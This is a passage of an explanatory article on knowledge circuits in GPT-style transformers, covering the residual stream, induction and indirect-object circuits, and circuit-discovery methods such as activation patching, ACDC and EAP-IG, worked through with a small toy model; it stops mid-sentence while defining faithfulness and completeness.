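# Knowledge circuits in GPT-style transformers, and the evidence for circuits as a general mechanism

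## How a GPT-style transformer turns a prompt into the next token

A knowledge circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that uses stored knowledge to answer a factual prompt, for example by producing "French" after "The official language of France is". *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for structures found in GPT-2 and TinyLLAMA, two small models with public weights. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out how the parts of a trained neural network produce its output. Knowledge circuits are also relevant to the larger claim that training on text forms many such circuits, that models reuse them across tasks, and that this reuse helps explain general ability.

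Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, mainly for translation. OpenAI's GPT series, which began in 2018, keeps only the half of the design that generates text. Given a stretch of text, a GPT-style model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. To write a paragraph, a program repeatedly picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

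### Tokens and the residual stream

Before the model runs, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens include common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. The same word can be cut differently depending on whether a space comes before it. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph".

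The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix, $W_E$. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Many newer models encode position inside the attention heads instead.

The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. "The official language of France is" has six tokens, so the model keeps six such vectors side by side. They stay the same length from the first layer to the last. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. Yao and colleagues write the update as

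$$R_l = R_{l-1} + \sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l, \qquad R_0 = I$$

where $R_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $A_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, $M_l$ is the output of its MLP layer and $I$ is the input embedding. The same running sum describes Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger model than GPT-2.

The plus signs matter a great deal. Substituting the equation into itself, layer after layer, gives

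$$R_L = I + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l\Big)$$

The final vector at each position is the embedding plus the outputs of all the components. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and one MLP layer, so its final vector is a sum of 409 vectors, leaving aside some constant terms. The input to a head in layer 20 is the embedding plus all outputs from layers 1 to 19, and the MLP layer there reads the same sum plus the outputs of layer 20's heads. Layer 20 can therefore read a vector that a head added in layer 3 without any component in between having to pass it on.

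This is why researchers can draw the model as a computation graph, with components as nodes and the outputs they pass to one another as edges. The graph is very dense. In GPT-2 medium, Yao and colleagues count an edge between nearly every pair of components. The main exception is heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and so cannot use each other's outputs.

A later component does not necessarily pick up what an earlier one wrote to the stream. Each component reads the stream through a matrix of input weights and writes to it through a matrix of output weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out most of this way of describing transformers, combines an earlier layer's output weights $W_O^1$ and a later layer's input weights $W_I^2$ into the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$, which acts as a set of "virtual weights" between the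 two layers. Where that product is close to zero, the later layer reads almost nothing of what the earlier one wrote.

Two heads can write to the stream in directions that do not overlap, because each head works with few dimensions, often 64 or 128, while the stream has hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands. What a component writes stays in the stream until another component subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues found certain neurons whose output weights nearly reverse their input weights, which suggests that some components do subtract what others have written.

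An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream. This makes a raw residual stream vector hard to interpret, so Elhage and colleagues preferred to study the terms that add up to it.

### What a head does and what an MLP layer does

An attention head computes three short vectors from the stream $x_j$ at each position: a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The query at the current position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together give a score, their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Most models also divide the score by a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

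$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets a position receive information from itself and earlier tokens but not from later ones. Finally, the head averages the values with these weights and maps the average back to the full width of the stream, giving the output $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Programmers usually implement all the heads of a layer as one big matrix multiplication, which Elhage and colleagues show is mathematically the same as running each head separately and adding the results.

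An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at one position, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother version called GELU. A neuron thus acts as a conditional rule that adds its vector when a certain combination is present in the stream, which is why much of the research on stored facts concerns MLP layers.

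After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into one logit per vocabulary token, which is the model's raw score for that token coming next. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

All the matrices start out random. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large amount of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average penalty. The causal mask prevents each position from using the token it has to predict, so a single run on a 1,000-token passage provides 999 predictions to learn from. Developers don't assign tasks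 to individual heads or neurons, and any division of labour among them after pretraining arose because it lowered the penalty.

The weights stay fixed after training. A prompt changes only the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes that prompt. The prompt "The official language of France is" does not contain the answer, so if a model completes it correctly, the answer has to come from the weights.

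### From bottom to top

Diagrams of transformers usually put the tokens at the bottom and the output at the top. The layers run once each, from bottom to top. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP layers change it within each position. The final vector at each position gives the model's prediction for the next token, so the vector at "France" gives a prediction for what follows "France". Pretraining uses the predictions at every position, but finding the next token after the whole prompt requires only the prediction at the last position, which here is "is".

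So information about France has to get from its own position to the last one, and only attention heads can move it there. A head in layer 10 reads the residual stream as it stood after layer 9 at every position, so it can't use anything that layers 10 and above compute at the position of "France". A head in a later layer may still move that information to the last position.

A toy model small enough to compute by hand includes all of these steps. Its residual stream has four dimensions, named France, language, French and Paris. At the token "France", the stream is (1, 0, 0, 0). At the last position, it starts as (0, 1, 0, 0), as if an earlier head had already copied over the information that the prompt is about a language.

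Next, one head's query at the last position matches the key of "France" well, so the head puts weight 0.9 on that token and the remaining 0.1 on a token with nothing to copy. (A score 2.2 higher than the other token's is enough, since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and 9/(9+1) = 0.9.) The head adds 0.9 on the France axis.

Then one neuron computes relu(France + language − 1), which here is relu(0.9 + 1 − 1) = 0.9, and adds twice that amount to the French axis.

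| Residual stream at the last position | France | language | French | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the head | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the neuron | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |

Suppose the vocabulary has only two possible outputs, "French" and "Paris", and the unembedding reads each one's logit from the axis with that name. The logits are 1.8 and 0, so the probability of "French" is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+e^0) = 6.05/7.05$, or 0.86. If the head is deleted, the neuron outputs relu(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, both logits are 0, and the probability of "French" drops to 0.5. The neuron needs both inputs, so deleting the language value instead has the same effect, because relu(0.9 + 0 − 1) is also 0.

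The head itself added nothing on the French axis. Its whole contribution to the answer runs through the neuron.

### Splitting a head in two, and adding up paths

A head uses four weight matrices, which act in pairs. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, so the query and key matrices affect the score only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream, which depends on the value and output matrices only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK and OV circuits of the head. This is a narrower use of "circuit" than in "knowledge circuit", which means a subgraph of the model that researchers have tested on a behaviour, so "part" is a safer word for each product.

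The QK part determines where the head attends, and the OV part determines what it copies from there. In the toy model, the QK part produces the weight of 0.9 on "France", and the OV part maps a 1 on the France axis to a contribution to that same axis. The two parts can vary independently, so with a different OV part, the same head could attend to "France" just as strongly but write "Europe".

With this split, the output of a very simple transformer comes apart completely. Take a model with one layer of heads and no MLP layer, and ignore normalisation (a rescaling step that real models include). Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, as a vector with a single 1 in the slot for that token. After the one layer, the stream at position $i$ is the token's own embedding plus what the heads brought in. Multiplying by the unembedding gives the logits:

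$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Every term is a path, one chain of edges from an input token to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion.

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. It uses no other token, so it can encode only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term starts at some token $j$, goes through one head and ends at the output. The QK part determines how strongly a current token like "is" attends to an earlier token like "France", and $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is a table of how much attending to a token like "France" raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads of such a model as collections of "skip-trigrams", each made up of an earlier token, the current token and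 the next token whose logit changes.

They could then work out what a trained one-layer model does from its weights, without running any text through it. By their measure, 10 of its 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. The tables also explained some peculiar errors. Suppose one head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK part depends only on the earlier and current tokens, and the OV part only on the earlier and next tokens, so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

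I don't think the result is easy to grasp, and its inventors didn't call it easy either. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Heads in a second layer can use the output of first-layer heads. A second-layer head can copy what a first-layer head has already copied, so the pair acts as one combined head with OV part $W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV}$. The first head's output can also enter the second head's queries or keys and change where it attends. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the combined heads did little to reduce the loss, but changes to the keys gave the model a new ability to continue repeated sequences. One first-layer head marked each position with the token before it. Second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, used these marks to find the token that had followed an earlier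 occurrence of the current token, and copied it. After one "Harry Potter", for example, the next "Harry" made "Potter" more likely.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 medium, a path can pass through one of 16 heads or none at each of 24 layers, which gives $17^{24}$ paths, about $3 \times 10^{29}$, without counting token positions or MLP layers. That is too many to list, so research on circuits depends on a few paths accounting for most of any given behaviour.

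### Where the sum stops being exact

In a full model, three things spoil the neat addition of paths.

MLP layers are nonlinear. In the toy model, the neuron outputs 0 for France alone, 0 for language alone, and 0.9 for the two together. The arithmetic gives no way to divide the 0.9 between France and language. Partly for this reason, Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their models, though they acknowledged that these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

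Before each component reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model normalises the vector by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and applying a fixed scaling and shift. Every step except the division can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so each component's effect on the logits depends on what all the others wrote.

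In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the usual shortcut for estimating a head's effect on a logit, which multiplies the head's output by the unembedding while holding the normalisation divisor at its recorded value. They compared this estimate with the real change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalised again. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect. When they replaced every divisor with a constant and briefly retrained the model, the error fell to zero. A control model that was retrained the same way but kept its normalisation had an error of 58%, so the retraining alone does not explain the drop. The altered GPT-2 models predicted text almost as well as the originals, which suggests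 that normalisation does little for language modelling, at least in this family. Even so, published figures for how much a head contributes to a logit in an ordinary GPT-2 deserve some caution.

The path sum treats the attention weights $A_{ij}$ as given numbers, but the model computes them from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights frozen. In their attention-only models, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. However, the frozen model doesn't show why a head attended where it did.

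The same method works for the other two obstacles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factor inside each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B at their values for one input. The frozen model gives the same output on that input, and its contributions add up to it. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) likewise treats whole modern models, and each of their layers, as nearly exact linear systems for a given input.

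A frozen model accounts for the one run it came from, but its predictions about a changed run need checking against the real model. In the toy model, freezing the neuron in the "on" state makes the French logit 2 × (France + language − 1). This correctly gives 1.8 on the original prompt and 0 when the France value is removed. But it gives −0.2 when only the language value is removed and −2 when both are removed, while the real model gives 0 in both cases. Arora and colleagues use the frozen version to pick out important neurons and the original model for the final test.

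### Reading the layers in between: the logit lens

Since every layer adds to the same vector, one can apply the unembedding before the final layer. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the residual stream after some middle layer, normalises it and multiplies it by $W_U$ as if it were the final residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) equivalently describes the lens as setting everything that later layers would have added to zero.

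The output is a ranking of the vocabulary for each layer. In GPT-2 the rankings tend to move steadily towards the final answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with a twelve-layer model and a sequence of the form A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and climb to first place at the last layer. Researchers also apply the lens to single components. Yao and colleagues normalise the output of one head or MLP layer and multiply it by $W_U$ to see which tokens that component promotes. This ranks the tokens, but it does not measure how much one component adds compared with another, because each output is normalised separately.

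The lens assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which the architecture does not guarantee. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other model families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. The lens is also systematically biased towards some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they measured a gap of 4 to 5 bits between the lens's average token probabilities and the model's own. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

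Their remedy, the tuned lens, first corrects the stream using one matrix and one constant vector per layer, trained to make the result match the model's final output as closely as possible. In an example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a model continues a phrase about the "best of times" with "worst". The plain lens shows the relevant steps only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows them starting six layers earlier.

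Because the tuned lens is a correction aimed at the final answer, it can show that answer too early. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to display the answer in place of the step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use a different method, the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change in the stream at a middle layer alters the final stream, at the same position and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix replaces all the remaining layers. The plain logit lens is the special case in which that matrix leaves the stream unchanged.

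Newer lenses are not always better than the plain logit lens. A self-described beginner reports in *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* that the logit lens ranked the model's eventual top token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This evidence is weak because it comes from a home-made implementation that used at most 150 sequences instead of 1,000, but it fits what Belrose and colleagues say about GPT-2.

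Any lens that learns a correction from text is also influenced by the choice of text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one Jacobian lens on English and another on Chinese for the model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, even when applied to identical vectors. Lenses refitted on the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10% of prompts at that layer. English words in a middle-layer readout might therefore reflect only the text used to fit the lens, and don't establish that the model works in English.

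Even a perfect translation into tokens would not show what the model does with the information. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and that they may depend on information that never appears as a top token. In the toy model, the stream is (0.9, 1, 0, 0) after the head has run and before the neuron has. The logit lens gives "French" and "Paris" 0.5 each at this point, exactly as it did before the head ran. But the model loses its answer if the head is deleted, so the head matters in a way the logit lens doesn't show.

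## What counts as a circuit, and how one is found

Most research on circuits relies on tests like deleting the toy model's head, in which researchers remove or replace part of a model's computation and measure how the output changes. The idea of a circuit came from work on image recognition and was later applied to language models.

### From vision networks to transformers

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, meaning directions in a layer's activations that respond to some property of the input, such as a curve. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models.

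Their circuits were small enough to understand by reading the weights. For example, one neuron detects cars by combining earlier features for windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. Another circuit recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The researchers tested their account of how the network detects curves by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

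The evidence for universality was weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also found that some neurons respond to more than one feature, such as one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues drew edges only between neighbouring layers, and each edge was a weight they could look up. Transformers needed a different approach because the residual stream connects every component to all later ones, and the attention heads determine for each prompt which positions exchange information. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this in very small models by multiplying out the weights. In larger models, researchers usually take whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and find the important edges by experiment.

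### The definition and its neighbours

Write the computation graph as $G = (N, E)$, where $N$ is the set of components and $E$ the set of edges between them. A circuit is a subgraph

$$C = (N_C, E_C), \qquad N_C \subseteq N, \quad E_C \subseteq E$$

that connects the input to the output and carries out a given behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, add that it should be the smallest subgraph that behaves like the whole model on the task.

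A "task" here is a set of prompts together with a metric, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Researchers also choose the nodes. They can treat an MLP layer as one node or as thousands of neurons, and a head as one node or as a separate node at each token position. A circuit is therefore always defined relative to the prompts, the metric and the choice of nodes.

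A circuit usually contains several paths. In the toy model, one path runs from "France" through the head and the neuron to "French", and another runs from the language value through the same neuron. Both paths are needed to produce the answer. The neuron is one component of this circuit and could also belong to others. The France axis is a feature, a piece of information that the head writes and the neuron reads.

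Circuits also differ from what researchers find with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose the toy model had another head that copied France to a fifth axis, and no later component read that axis. A probe could identify the country perfectly from that axis, but deleting the head would not change any logit. The probe would show only that the information is present. To include a head in a circuit, researchers have to show that changing the head affects the output.

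### Two hard cases

The whole model reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, so it would count as a circuit if the definition didn't require the smallest subgraph that does so. In practice, researchers accept a subgraph that is small enough. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, kept 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small to reach 70%, which is about a quarter of the 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues count in that model. Any cut-off is a convention, but a circuit with a quarter of the edges explains much less than one with 1%.

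The other hard case is a component that the model needs for every task. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer works almost like an extension of the embedding, and removing it damages the model on many tasks. Under the definition, it belongs to the circuit for each of those tasks, since each behaviour fails without it. But including it helps very little in explaining how the model does any one task.

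Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore propose two further checks. Consistency measures how often the same parts recur across examples of one task. Specificity measures how much more removing a circuit harms its own task than other tasks. In their tests, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers did well on consistency but poorly on specificity.

The choice of replacement for a removed output also affects whether a general-purpose component ends up in the circuit. If a head does the same thing on every English sentence and researchers set its output to zero, later components lose information they depend on, the model's answer gets worse, and the head counts as part of the circuit. If researchers instead insert the head's output from a similar sentence about another country, almost nothing changes and the head is left out. The second method isolates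 what differs between the two sentences, which is usually closer to what researchers want to explain.

### The induction circuit

The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found belong to the simplest well-understood circuit in language models, which continues a repeated sequence. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a model should complete with "ley". Two heads in different layers are enough:

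1. At the position of "ley", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds a mark to the residual stream, in effect "the token before this one was Durs".
2. At the end of the prompt, where the current token is again "Durs", an induction head in a later layer computes its query from that token.
3. The induction head's key at "ley" picks up the mark. The query and the key match, so the head attends to "ley".
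4. Its OV part copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

To check for an induction head, researchers run the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. An induction head still picks out the right continuation, without using stored knowledge such as facts about the Dursleys.

A single layer of attention heads cannot perform induction, because a first-layer key at the token "ley" can depend only on that token and its position, not on earlier tokens. Induction heads form during pretraining, often suddenly.

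This circuit also shows why a list of separate paths would be a poor description, since its paths all meet at one induction head. The first "Durs" affects the head's key, the last "Durs" affects its query, and "ley" supplies its value. The key and query affect only where the head attends.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a larger circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

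GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out most of a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They sorted these heads into seven classes.

| Heads | Position where they act | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | mark "went" as following "John" |
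| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | record where the name occurred before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
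| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. This method replaces what one head sends to chosen later components with values from a sentence containing three unrelated names, while the rest of the model runs on the original sentence. Only a few late heads affected the logits directly. The three name movers attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. When they simulated full attention to a name, that name was among these heads' top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

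They then looked for heads that changed the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads transmit both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position has the greater effect. Here the induction heads mainly help supply that position, whereas in the repeated-sequence circuit they copy the next token, so a head's role in one circuit does not reliably predict its role in another.

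Unexpectedly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Whatever the cause, a part can do important work even if removing it barely affects the model's performance.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average output on the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. Every head in the circuit contributed, though some contributed only about 1% of the total.

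In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, performance should have dropped equally in both. It did when they removed random sets of heads or entire classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so something outside the circuit evidently contributes to the task.

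A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But removing random sets or classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was missing more. Ranking the circuits only by how well they reproduced the answer would therefore have put the less complete one first.

If the model relies on detecting repeated names, as the account implies, mentioning Mary twice should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the general procedure, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

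The circuit includes only attention heads, and the MLP layers stayed in place throughout. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm to the behaviour, but removing all the later ones together destroyed it. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of its prompts correctly. The 99.3% from Wang and colleagues is a more lenient measure, which only requires the model to rank "Mary" above "John".

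### Activation patching

Most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching, in which researchers insert an activation recorded on one prompt into a run on another. They start with a clean prompt, such as "The official language of France is", and a corrupted one that changes a key detail, such as replacing "France" with "Italy". They run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the clean prompt but replace one component's output with the saved value. If "French" becomes much less likely, that component was carrying information that distinguishes France from Italy.

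For a component $n$, the measured effect is

$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')) - F(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $F$ the metric. The expectation is an average over many prompt pairs. The arrow means that the output of $n$ on the clean prompt is overwritten by its output on the corrupted one. Researchers can patch an edge in the same way, by changing what one component receives from another while leaving the sender's other connections alone.

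Some researchers replace a component's output with zero or an average instead of a value from another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but a component may never output anything close to zero in normal use, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and switched to averages. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation to find their knowledge circuits, which makes general-purpose components more likely to appear in them.

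Patching measures a real change in the model's output, but each component or edge needs its own run. Testing every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs per prompt. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute.

### Pruning edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with the one it has on a corrupted prompt. If removing an edge moves the output distribution further from the full model's by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves the edge out. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

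Yao and colleagues adapted this to facts. Their score for an edge $e$ is the loss in log-probability of the correct answer when they remove the edge:

$$S(e) = \log p_G(\text{answer}) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(\text{answer})$$

They remove the edge if $S(e) < \tau$. In the toy model, the probability of "French" is 0.86, and it falls to 0.5 if the neuron no longer receives the head's output. The score of that edge is $\log 0.86 - \log 0.5$, or about 0.54, so the edge stays if the threshold is, say, 0.01. Leaving aside how the head computes its attention weights, the results for the other edges are as follows.

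| Edge removed | Probability of "French" | $S(e)$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron → output | 0.50 | 0.54 | keep |
| head → output | 0.86 | 0 | remove |
| language value → output | 0.86 | 0 | remove |
| head → neuron | 0.50 | 0.54 | keep |
| language value → neuron | 0.50 | 0.54 | keep |
| "France" → head | 0.50 | 0.54 | keep |

The four remaining edges form the circuit. Their scores add up to 2.16, but deleting the entire circuit would lower the log-probability by only 0.54. A score therefore indicates how much the model depends on an edge, not the edge's share of the answer.

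The rule also removes every edge with a negative score, which means that removing the edge makes the right answer more likely. So a circuit found this way can do better than the full model.

Redundant parts cause a different problem. Suppose two heads do the same job and either one is enough. If researchers test each head separately against the intact model, both heads score zero, and a circuit that leaves both out fails. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so after it drops one head, it keeps the other. The resulting circuit works but contains only half of the mechanism, and the order of the tests determines which half.

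Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that people had found by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the earlier circuit. On the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, and found them with a different metric only at very low thresholds.

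Results also varied with the metric and the replacement values. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

### Gradient shortcuts

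Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the thousands of separate runs by estimating all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which a loss $L$ changes when an activation changes slightly. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat{S}(e) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. One forward run on each prompt supplies the outputs, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge.

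The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. In the toy model, this assumption makes the estimate too small. Let the loss be $-\log p(\text{French})$, and let the corrupted prompt replace "France" with a word that has no value on the France axis, without changing the attention weights. The loss actually changes by 0.54, as before, but EAP estimates 0.26, less than half of that. The model is already fairly confident at the clean prompt, so a small change in the logit there has little effect on the log-probability.

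EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one (IG stands for integrated gradients):

$$S(e) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Inside the loss, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, so the model runs on blends of them. The toy estimate rises to 0.48 with $m = 5$, the value Hanna and colleagues chose, and approaches 0.54 with more steps. The method takes roughly $m$ times as much computation as EAP, but the amount does not grow with the number of edges.

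In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits of the same size on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried. On matching a verb to its subject, EAP circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, because smaller ones left out the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which nearly everything else depends on. EAP-IG still could not fully replace patching. On the indirect-object task, with logit difference as the metric, its circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

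*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps EAP's formula but takes the gradient from a frozen model, as Arora and colleagues do to pick out important neurons. For a GELU neuron, RelP uses the ratio of output to input, where EAP uses the slope of the curve at that input. Like EAP, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

They compared the estimates with real activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for EAP's node-level counterpart, which is no better than guessing. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. Arora and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP with one backward pass beat integrated gradients with ten in almost all settings.

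RelP requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture. A high average correlation between two methods also does not guarantee that they will pick the same circuit, and Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP often select quite different circuits. All the fast methods are best seen as ways to propose a circuit, which researchers then have to test by running the original model with everything outside the circuit ablated.

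### Faithfulness and completeness

That test usually yields two numbers. Let $F(G)$ be the metric for the full model, $F(C)$ its value when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, $F(G \setminus C)$ its value when they ablate the circuit itself, and $F(\varnothing)$ its value when they ablate everything. Then

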